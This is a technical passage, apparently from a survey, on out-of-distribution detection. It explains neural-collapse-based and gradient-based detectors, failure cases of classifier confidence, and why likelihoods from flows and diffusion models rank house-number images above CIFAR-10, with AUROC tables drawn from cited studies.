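With $K$ classes, the equal angles between class means have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. Two means therefore point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten are about 96° apart. The $K$ means span only $K-1$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the means of the ten CIFAR-10 classes span nine dimensions and leave 503 unused.

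Real networks show the pattern only partly. The usual measure of the first property is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. The value falls to zero as collapse becomes complete. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) applies the theory to ordinary pretrained networks on the grounds that the trend begins early in training.

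Under complete collapse, all four classic scores would respond to an input that lies far from every class mean in an unused direction. The table gives an example with ten classes, assuming an overall mean of zero, no biases, and weights scaled so that an ID input has a logit of 10 for its own class. Distances are in units of the length of a class mean. The last column uses features rescaled to length one, as the nearest-neighbour score does.

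| Where the features land | Maximum softmax | Energy | Distance to nearest class mean | The same after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a class mean | 0.9999 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway between two class means | 0.49 | 5.2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Halfway from the centre to a class mean | 0.97 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At the centre | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 | Undefined |
| At right angles to all class means, same length | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

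The first row shows ID inputs. The scores differ most in the third row, where the energy drops by half but the rescaled distance is still zero. No score can detect an OOD input whose features land on a class mean, because an ID input has the same features.

### Low dimension and the number of training examples

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels or features. One can estimate it by counting neighbours, because if the data fill $d$ dimensions, doubling a small radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$. For example, a point with 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2 suggests three dimensions.

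A low intrinsic dimension makes it cheaper to cover the ID data, but the saving must be large, since even ten dimensions can require far too many examples. Collapse goes further, because it shrinks each class almost to a point. If every class fits in a cell of diameter $\tau$, the number of cells equals the number of classes, and the earlier formula becomes

$$N \ge \frac{K}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

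With $\epsilon = \delta = 5\%$, this gives 1,060 examples for ten classes and about 198,000 for 1,000 classes. The 1.2 million training images of ImageNet-1K are more than enough.

This calculation falls short of a guarantee for two reasons. First, it treats the features as fixed before the examples are drawn, but in practice the network learns its features from those same images. Second, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite evidence that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set, so new ID images may lie much farther from their class mean than the training images do.

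The calculation also assumes that OOD features lie more than $\tau$ from ID features, which ID data alone cannot establish. Photographs of foxes vary in much the same ways as photographs of dogs, so a low-dimensional surface that fits the dog photographs could also pass through the fox photographs. Even if no image is both ID and OOD, a network can give an ID image and an OOD image the same features. Collapse may therefore reduce the number of examples needed from an impossible number to a few, but eliminate the perfect rule that existed in the space of images.

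### Where the features of unfamiliar images land

Ben Ammar and colleagues propose a fifth property, that the average OOD feature vector becomes perpendicular to the ID class means as training proceeds. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean of the OOD features. This average fell towards zero for both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For the transformer, the ID classes formed separate clusters and the OOD images lay near the origin when plotted along the two main directions of the ID features.

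Their detector, also called NECO, uses the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main ID directions:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto the first few principal components of the ID features. The score is close to 1 for a vector inside the ID subspace and 0 for a vector perpendicular to it. A theorem in the same work proves that, under the first two properties of collapse and the proposed fifth, the score of the OOD mean is zero.

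Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns only the OOD mean, which doesn't determine where individual images lie. Suppose OOD images divide evenly among the ten class means, and all share the same small displacement in an unused direction. The class means cancel in the average, leaving only the displacement, which is perpendicular to all of them. The OOD mean then scores zero, even though each OOD image lies almost on a class mean and scores nearly 1.

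Tests on real images are therefore more informative. The table gives AUROC in percent from the experiments of Ben Ammar and colleagues.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax | Energy | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.1 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.3 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
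| Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K | Average of five sets | 88.3 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| SwinV2 transformer, ImageNet-1K | Average of five sets | 78.8 | 73.6 | 80.6 |

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the geometric score is 11 points better than the maximum softmax probability on house numbers but five points worse on the object photographs of CIFAR-10. The house numbers evidently fall outside the main in-distribution directions more often than the objects do.

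The transformer results are weaker evidence for the geometry itself, because for transformers Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the score by the largest logit, which measures confidence. The full pattern for 1,000 classes also needs 999 dimensions, more than a transformer with 768 features has. Ben Ammar and colleagues report weaker results on DeiT, another transformer, and suggest that its unusual training procedure may be the reason.

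*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* gives a slightly different description, in which ID features lie closer to the weight vectors of their predicted classes than OOD features do, and ID clusters lie farther from the origin. One check used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, which is again a far-OOD pair.

Other researchers train networks to produce more separation. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds a loss that pushes the features of auxiliary outlier images into directions perpendicular to every class's weight vector. *BootOOD* (2025) uses synthetic OOD images instead of real ones and trains an extra output branch to give them shorter feature vectors than ID images. The use of such losses suggests that ordinary training does not always put unfamiliar images in the unused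 directions.

### How collapse relates to the choice of detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the geometry of a trained network is related to which detectors work best on it. They described each network by eight measurements of collapse on its training data and ranked the detectors by how well they worked on that network. They then used a Mantel test to check whether networks with similar geometry also had similar detector rankings. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70 in four training settings, and it remained significant after they controlled for accuracy on in-distribution data.

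Detectors that measure closeness to class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as collapse increased. When collapse was weak, detectors based on gradients or on reconstruction of the features did better. The degree of collapse varied greatly between networks. On one measure of the mismatch between class means and weight vectors, where zero is a perfect match, the VGG-13 networks averaged 0.03 to 0.13 and the fine-tuned vision transformers averaged 0.85 to 1.27, depending on the dataset.

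They also used the eight measurements to choose a shortlist of about eight detectors out of 22 for a new network, without any OOD data. They fitted the selection rule on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They then compared the best detector on each shortlist with the best of all 22, using a risk measure instead of AUROC. The average shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector used everywhere. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

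These correlations concern the ranking of detectors, so they do not show that collapse makes detection succeed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite more direct evidence from an experiment by other researchers, who controlled the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse improved detection but made the network worse at handling new data.

### Gradients and curvature

Detectors can also use regularity in a network's gradients. The gradient of an output measures how sensitive that output is to a small change in each weight. Seleznova and colleagues' detector, GradPCA, uses the gradient of the largest logit. Computing the principal components of these gradients directly would be impractical because a modern network has millions of weights.

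The output layer shows why there is a shortcut. Without biases, the largest logit is $w_c^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $c$ is the predicted class. Its gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $\phi(x)$, and its gradient with respect to every other class's weights is zero. For two images $x$ and $x'$, the inner product of these gradients is therefore

$$\begin{cases}\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x') & \text{if the network predicts the same class for both,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

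In well-trained networks, a similar pattern holds approximately for the gradients of all the weights. The gradients for two images are strongly related if the images share a class and weakly related otherwise. This is an aspect of neural tangent kernel alignment (the kernel is the matrix of inner products between gradients). The gradients of ID images therefore lie close to a space with at most one dimension per class.

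GradPCA averages the gradients within each class and finds the principal components of these $K$ averages. With $\bar g(x)$ for the gradient minus its overall mean and $P$ for the projection onto the components, its score is

$$S_{\text{GradPCA}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\bar g(x)\rVert}{\lVert\bar g(x)\rVert}.$$

This has the same form as the NECO score. The score is the absolute cosine between an image's features and the mean features of its predicted class if one uses only the output layer, keeps all $K$ directions, skips mean subtraction and assumes that the network classifies its training images correctly. Using more layers adds information that the final features may have lost.

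Seleznova and colleagues also derive one-sided certificates for these detectors. If all ID gradients lie in a known subspace, an input with a gradient outside it cannot be ID. A gradient inside the subspace does not prove that an input is ID, because OOD inputs may have gradients there too.

In tests on six combinations of network and ID dataset, GradPCA had the highest average AUROC and was among the top three detectors in almost every case. The same study compared networks with similar architecture and ID accuracy, one first trained on a large general dataset and the other trained only on the ID data. Geometric detectors such as GradPCA, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours did best on the pretrained networks, while energy and other measures of abnormal behaviour were more competitive on the networks trained only on ID data. Networks that are similarly accurate on known classes can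 therefore differ in how well they separate those classes from unknown ones.

Park and colleagues found a related pattern in which the loss had higher curvature on OOD data, meaning that it bent more sharply when the weights changed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature over a whole dataset was about 203 on ID data, 1,228 on near-OOD data and 3,417 on far-OOD data. For ImageNet-1K, the values were 702, 1,171 and 1,972. Near-OOD curvature was therefore about 6 times ID curvature for CIFAR-10, but only 1.7 times for ImageNet-1K. For single images, the average curvature also tended to be higher on OOD data, with a wider spread.

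### The absence of familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis suggests why unfamiliar images might land near the origin. Each feature of a trained network responds to patterns that helped to classify the training images, such as fur, wheels or wings, and the logit of a class is a weighted sum of these responses. An object of a new class usually shows fewer of these patterns, so fewer features respond strongly and the largest logit is lower. According to the hypothesis, detectors succeed mainly because familiar patterns are missing, and the object's new patterns have little effect because the network may have no features for them.

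Activation counts fit this account. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes activated an average of about ten features above 1, while images of the other four classes activated about six features above 1.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make an image look OOD. One test on photographs of everyday objects used the largest logit as the detector score. The AUROC fell from 67.1% when both known and new objects were sharp to 54.0% when only the known objects were blurred. This is because a blurred object activates few familiar features, even though its class has not changed.

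A second prediction is that a detector can miss an unknown object when a photograph also contains a known one. If a dog, a known class, stands beside an unknown machine, the dog activates its usual features and the largest logit stays high, so the detector can accept the image however strange the machine is. Scoring each object separately would help if the system can find the unknown object.

New classes that share many features with a known class are the hardest to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse such classes with known ones at high confidence. The fox and dog example is one such case.

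### The case against classifier-based detection

Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring function cannot remove these failures, because they follow from how the task is set up. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A logit-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is among the known labels. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

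In their simplest example, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of images correctly, and they then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks required features common to many animals, but not features that separate cats from dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

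Tight clusters would not have prevented this failure. Each of the three known classes can collapse perfectly to its own mean while the network also maps dogs to the cat mean. A detector that uses only the features then cannot distinguish dogs from cats, although one with access to the pixels still could.

To estimate how often the features of larger networks fail to separate ID from OOD data, Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out examples. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on difficult data such as ImageNet-OOD, a set of images chosen to show only new classes.

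They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector, but it is the error of a linear rule. Suppose cats have a feature value of 1, dogs a value of −1, and airplanes a value of 0. Any linear score puts the airplanes between the two animals and has an AUROC of 50%, whereas distance from zero separates the airplanes from both animals perfectly. A linear rule can separate groups much more easily in a space with hundreds of features, so the oracle is a reasonable guide, but it is not a proven limit.

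Part of the Mahalanobis score's error comes from features that vary without distinguishing ID from OOD data. Li and colleagues computed principal components from the combined ID and OOD features, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and chose the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the score and the oracle. The features therefore contained much of the necessary information, but the original score did not use it.

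The useful directions differed between OOD datasets. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A designer therefore cannot pick the best directions without knowing which OOD data will arrive.

Selecting feature directions using only ID data recovers some of the loss. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected features onto the main directions of the training data before scoring them. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the score was still not in the leading group of detectors. Li and colleagues tested two existing methods with a similar aim, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, on vision transformers with ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. Both methods improved little or not at all on the plain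 Mahalanobis score.

Many ImageNet photographs are hard to label because they show objects from several of its classes, and networks are less confident about them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as in-distribution data, the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was about 60%.

Detectors can also make the opposite error, accepting an unfamiliar input because the network confidently misclassifies it. Scores based on logits performed close to chance on pictures of striped textures, even though stripes look nothing like a typical ImageNet photograph. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

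Li and colleagues report a similar failure in language. At the same threshold, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, which is no better than random scores would do. But SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so accepting its examples is correct under the definition that most benchmarks use. The result counts against these detectors only if they are meant to flag every change of source.

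Some detectors use uncertainty about the model's weights, in the hope that it will be high far from the training data. This uncertainty shrinks as ID examples accumulate, even though OOD inputs can still occur. Li and colleagues fitted such a model to ResNet-18 features in an experiment with three classes. As the training set grew, its detection performance worsened and approached that of a model with a single fixed set of weights.

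Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Even the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, had an oracle error of more than 5 percentage points on ImageNet-OOD.

### For which shifts the substitute measure works

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on which OOD inputs will arrive and how often, and ID training data don't include that information. A detector trained only on ID data therefore has to use a substitute for the probability, and its success depends on how often the two give the same answer.

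Features that are better for telling known classes apart also tend to be better for detecting inputs that belong to none of them. In tests by Li and colleagues on 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for detection by maximum softmax probability. The relation was nearly linear up to about 75% accuracy and more variable above it on ImageNet-OOD.

The table sorts inputs by what they do to the features and to the classifier's confidence.

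| Input | Usual effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New class with few of the known patterns, such as house numbers for an object classifier | Features far from the class means, or low confidence | The detector usually flags it correctly |
| New class that shares the patterns of a known one, such as dogs when the network knows cats | Features overlap with those of the known class | The detector often accepts it |
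| Unfamiliar texture that resembles one useful pattern, such as stripes | High confidence in a known class | Scores based on logits often accept it |
| New object beside a known one | The known object activates its usual features | The detector may accept the image |
| Known object that is blurred or partly hidden | Few familiar features respond | The detector may flag an ID class |
| Image with several correct labels | Confidence divides between the labels | Scores based on confidence may flag an ID image |

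How different an input looks from the training data only roughly predicts whether a network will separate it from familiar inputs. The house numbers and the stripes both look unlike ordinary photographs of objects, but the stripes can strongly activate a feature the classifier relies on. The number and variety of known classes also matter. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs features that separate them, and those features are more likely to distinguish a fox from the known classes than the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

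Whether a detector should flag a change in the appearance of known classes depends on its purpose. Designers usually train a network to give the same label to a dog in sunlight and a dog in fog, which tends to remove the difference from its features. This helps when the aim is to find new classes, but it makes it harder for an operator to detect that a camera has changed.

Good benchmark results are compatible with complete failure on some images. Suppose that a share $p$ of OOD images have scores distributed exactly like ID scores, and that the detector separates the rest perfectly. The AUROC is then

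$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + (1-p) = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

If a detector separated some OOD images perfectly and gave the rest the same distribution of scores as ID data, an AUROC of 90% would mean that one OOD image in five was indistinguishable from ID data. At 78.2%, the best post-hoc result on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, the share would be about 44%. Real scores overlap more gradually, so these shares are not estimates of how many images a network confuses. They show that a network can separate most unfamiliar images in a test set while still mapping a substantial minority onto classes it was trained on.

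## Why density models fail on pairs that look easy

Density models trained on CIFAR-10 do far worse than random scoring at detecting images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Their AUROC is about 6%, while scores from a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92% to 96% on the same pair in the tests of NECO described above. A density model estimates the probability density of the ID images, and the detector flags any input where that density is low. This method is more direct than reading a classifier's confidence, needs no class labels, and does not depend on features that a network learned for another purpose. If detectors succeed because unfamiliar images lie far from familiar ones, it should work at least as well as a classifier's confidence on a pair this different.

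### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this failure mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution $p_Z$. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

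where the last term measures how much the network stretches the space around $x$. Training raises the average log density of the training images. Researchers in this field call the density of an input its likelihood, and they often report it in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$ for an image with $D$ values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Flow trained on | Bits per dimension on its own test images | Bits per dimension on OOD images |
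|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. The geometric mean density of the house-number images was therefore about $10^{994}$ times that of the CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of density model showed the same effect. Averaging five flows did not remove it, and neither would stopping training early. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

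The effect disappears when the datasets swap roles. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the AUROC in both directions with Glow and an earlier flow, RealNVP.

| ID data | OOD data | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 |
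| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.99 | 99.96 |

The distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so distance by itself cannot explain a result of 6% in one direction and 98% in the other.

An AUROC of 6% shows that the likelihood contains information, since reversing the score would give 94%, but the reversed score would fail on other OOD data. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that a density model trained on Fashion-MNIST has an AUROC of 16.5% on handwritten digits and 100% on random noise. An engineer with only ID data cannot know which direction to use.

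### High density and typical inputs

An input can have a very high density under a distribution and still look nothing like a sample from it. In a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it peaks at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates, which average 1 each, so samples lie near $r = \sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. About 95% of them fall between 30.2 and 33.0.

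For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, times as high as at radius 31.6. Samples practically never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows like $r^{999}$, and multiplying it by the density gives a probability proportional to $r^{999}e^{-r^2/2}$, which is largest at about 31.6. A detector that flags low densities would treat the origin as the most normal input possible.

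Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, has average pixel values close to those of CIFAR-10, but 11% to 21% lower variance in the three colour channels. Their approximate calculation for a simplified flow model predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the network's weights were. It also implied that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood of any image, and tests on both datasets confirmed this.

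Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single input, the test computes

$$T(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over ID data. A large value indicates OOD data. In the Gaussian example, $-\log p$ varies among samples with a standard deviation of about 22, and the origin lies 500 below the average, so the test flags it easily. The 2019 work reports success on several of the difficult pairs. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proposed a different test from the same starting point.

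The typicality test still uses only an image's density. The point $(31.6, 0, \dots, 0)$ has the same density as an ordinary sample, so the test accepts it, although no sample has nearly all its length in one coordinate. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) move every sample of a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the origin. The moved samples have the same distribution of densities as the originals, so the likelihood and the typicality test both separate them no better than guessing.

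They also question why typical inputs should count as normal. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, all heads is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set leaves it out. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not justify flagging everything outside it.

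### Whether the model or the data is at fault

According to the typicality account, even a perfect density model could give house numbers a high likelihood. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took. If house numbers have zero density under that distribution, a perfect model would detect every one, and the failure must come from errors in the learned density. They acknowledge that the assumption that the two distributions have disjoint supports cannot be tested.

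If density models fail because the in-distribution and OOD data overlap, then a worse model can, oddly, be a better detector. This happened in an experiment where a trained flow served as the true distribution and another flow was trained on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as OOD data, the imperfect copy had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. This result makes overlap a less attractive explanation but does not refute it.

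A density model can give OOD images higher probability than ID images while still generating almost perfect images. In an example from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, the ID distribution is uniform over a million images and the OOD distribution is uniform over 10,000 others. If a model spreads slightly more than 1% of its probability evenly over the OOD images and the rest evenly over the ID images, each OOD image gets a higher probability than any ID image. The model's average log-likelihood on ID data falls by only about 0.01, and about 99 of every 100 images it generates are still ID.

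The effect can be far larger in many dimensions. A region half as wide as another in each of 3,072 dimensions has $2^{-3072}$ times the volume. If a model gives the smaller region only a billionth of its probability, the density there is still about $2^{3042}$ times as high. A region about 0.47 times as wide would produce the 3,300-bit gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. A model can therefore give house numbers a high density and never generate one.

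### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density would be unreliable even without estimation error, because it depends on how one describes the data. If $z = g(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Changing coordinates lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it brings them together. For example, let $x$ be a brightness between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Recording it as $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead loses no information.

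| Measurement | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| $x = 0.9$ | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The dark measurement looks unusual in the original coordinate. If we square the measurements, both look equally normal, and if we raise them to the fourth power, the bright one looks unusual. The typicality test has the same problem, because squaring makes the density 1 everywhere and every input is then perfectly typical. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking, provided that the original density is positive everywhere. Pixel values are one choice of coordinates, which the designers of cameras and image formats made for purposes other than detecting unusual inputs.

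However, no change of coordinates turns a density of zero into a positive one. If the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, low density identifies OOD inputs in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh therefore disagree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath partly about the supports. They reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make its density positive everywhere. The question matters less for a trained flow, because its density is positive everywhere anyway.

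A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because the factor $|g'(x)|$ cancels. The denominator is a background density that describes where OOD inputs are expected. Measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues show what a good background could achieve. A Glow model trained on SVHN encoded house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 for the model trained on CIFAR-10. With the SVHN model as the background, the log ratio for the average house number would therefore be about −1,020 bits, which correctly counts against it.

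The same figures show why the plain likelihood fails. House numbers are so simple that the extra 0.33 bits for using the wrong model still leave them well below the 3.464 bits of a CIFAR-10 image. In general, if images come from a distribution $q$ and the model is $p$, their average log-likelihood is

$$-H(q) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the images and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the penalty for the mismatch. Low entropy can outweigh a large mismatch. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this account and studies how changing the entropy affects the gap between ID and OOD likelihoods.

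### What a flow learns from pixels

These arguments allow a model to give high density to some OOD images, but they do not explain why house numbers should be among them. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason in the architecture of flows. A coupling layer, the basic unit of Glow and RealNVP, splits an image into two parts and updates one part using the other:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

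The layer copies $x_{\text{id}}$, and a neural network computes $s$ and $t$ from it. The sum of the values in $s$ adds to the log-likelihood. If $t$ nearly cancels the pixels in $x_{\text{change}}$, the layer can multiply the small remainder by a large factor without pushing the result into the tails of the Gaussian. The likelihood is therefore high when half the pixels are easy to predict from the other half.

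Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in photographs of both animals and house numbers, and large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict. A flow trained only on clothing could fill in the missing pixels of handwritten digits. When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the capacity of the network that computes $s$ and $t$, the flow gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

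Flows can separate these datasets when trained to do so. One flow, trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of celebrity faces, separated the two clearly. But it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the training did not carry over to another kind of OOD data.

Replacing pixels with features had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features per image from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC rose from 6.0% to 73.3% on house numbers and from 56.0% to 99.99% on celebrity faces. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension cannot fully explain the failure.

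### Density combined with local dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, connect the missing volume to local dimension, the intrinsic dimension of the model's images around a given point. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99% of its probability on a thin sheet, about 1 by 1 by 0.001 units, and 1% on a thread far away, about 1 by 0.001 by 0.001 units. The thread's density is about ten times as high because it is thin in one more direction, even though only one sample in a hundred comes from it.

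In this example, each additional missing dimension multiplies the possible density by another 1,000. This explains why the paradox appears only when the OOD images are simpler than the ID images. A model that gave high density to more complex images would also have to give them a large share of its probability, so it would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ noticeably changes the image. They calibrate this count on ID data. The table gives AUROC in percent for four scores. For each ID dataset, all four scores use the same trained flow.

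| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.3 | 39.1 | 98.7 |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 29.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 83.5 | 47.9 | 77.1 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 93.6 | 65.5 | 98.7 |

The complexity correction uses an image compressor to measure how simple each image is. It fixes the best-known failure but worsens detection in the opposite direction. The Fashion-MNIST tests mentioned above show the same trade-off, with the correction raising the AUROC on handwritten digits from 16.5% to 93.2% but lowering it on random noise from 100% to 49.0%.

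The last row somewhat overstates performance. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best pair for each OOD dataset. An engineer would have to choose both thresholds without that dataset. Adding the dimension also can't lower this AUROC, because one of the allowed pairs ignores it.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause because the model's own samples also have lower likelihoods than OOD images. But the example with a million images has this property too, since 99% of that model's samples are lower-probability images. Small errors in regions of tiny volume are compatible with both accounts, and the architecture helps explain which images fall in those regions.

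### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have largely replaced flows as image generators, but their likelihoods fail in the same way. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 6.4% on house numbers, almost the same as the flow's. Adding local dimension raised it to 94.4%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also notes that computing a diffusion model's exact likelihood does not remove the problem. It describes alternatives that measure how well the model reconstructs an image or how the image changes as noise is added.

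Two papers from 2025 keep the likelihood but change how the detector uses it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* applied the typicality test to single images and reported significant gains on house numbers and single-colour images. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues computed the likelihood of a pretrained network's features instead of pixels. They report results on par with the best current detectors and conclude that properties of image space, not likelihood itself, cause the failures. This supports the point about coordinates, although pretrained features also discard information and bring in knowledge from other data.

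*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) criticises earlier corrections for reducing a model to one or a few numbers, and instead compares the responses of many parts of a density model. However, its method evaluates whole batches of inputs, which is easier than evaluating a single image.

A classifier's confidence easily separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and a flow trained without labels also contains enough information to separate them. Yet the flow's likelihood ranks them almost perfectly in the wrong order, because it depends mainly on how predictable the pixels are. Benign structure in the data is therefore not enough to explain why detectors succeed. A detector succeeds when its score measures something that differs between the ID and OOD data in the direction its designer assumed.

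## Information that practical detectors have and the theorems withhold

The impossibility theorems assume that a learner sees only examples of ID data. Engineers usually give detectors more information. They may train a detector on pictures of things outside the ID data, start from a network pretrained on millions of photographs, supply lists of words, or tune settings on OOD images.

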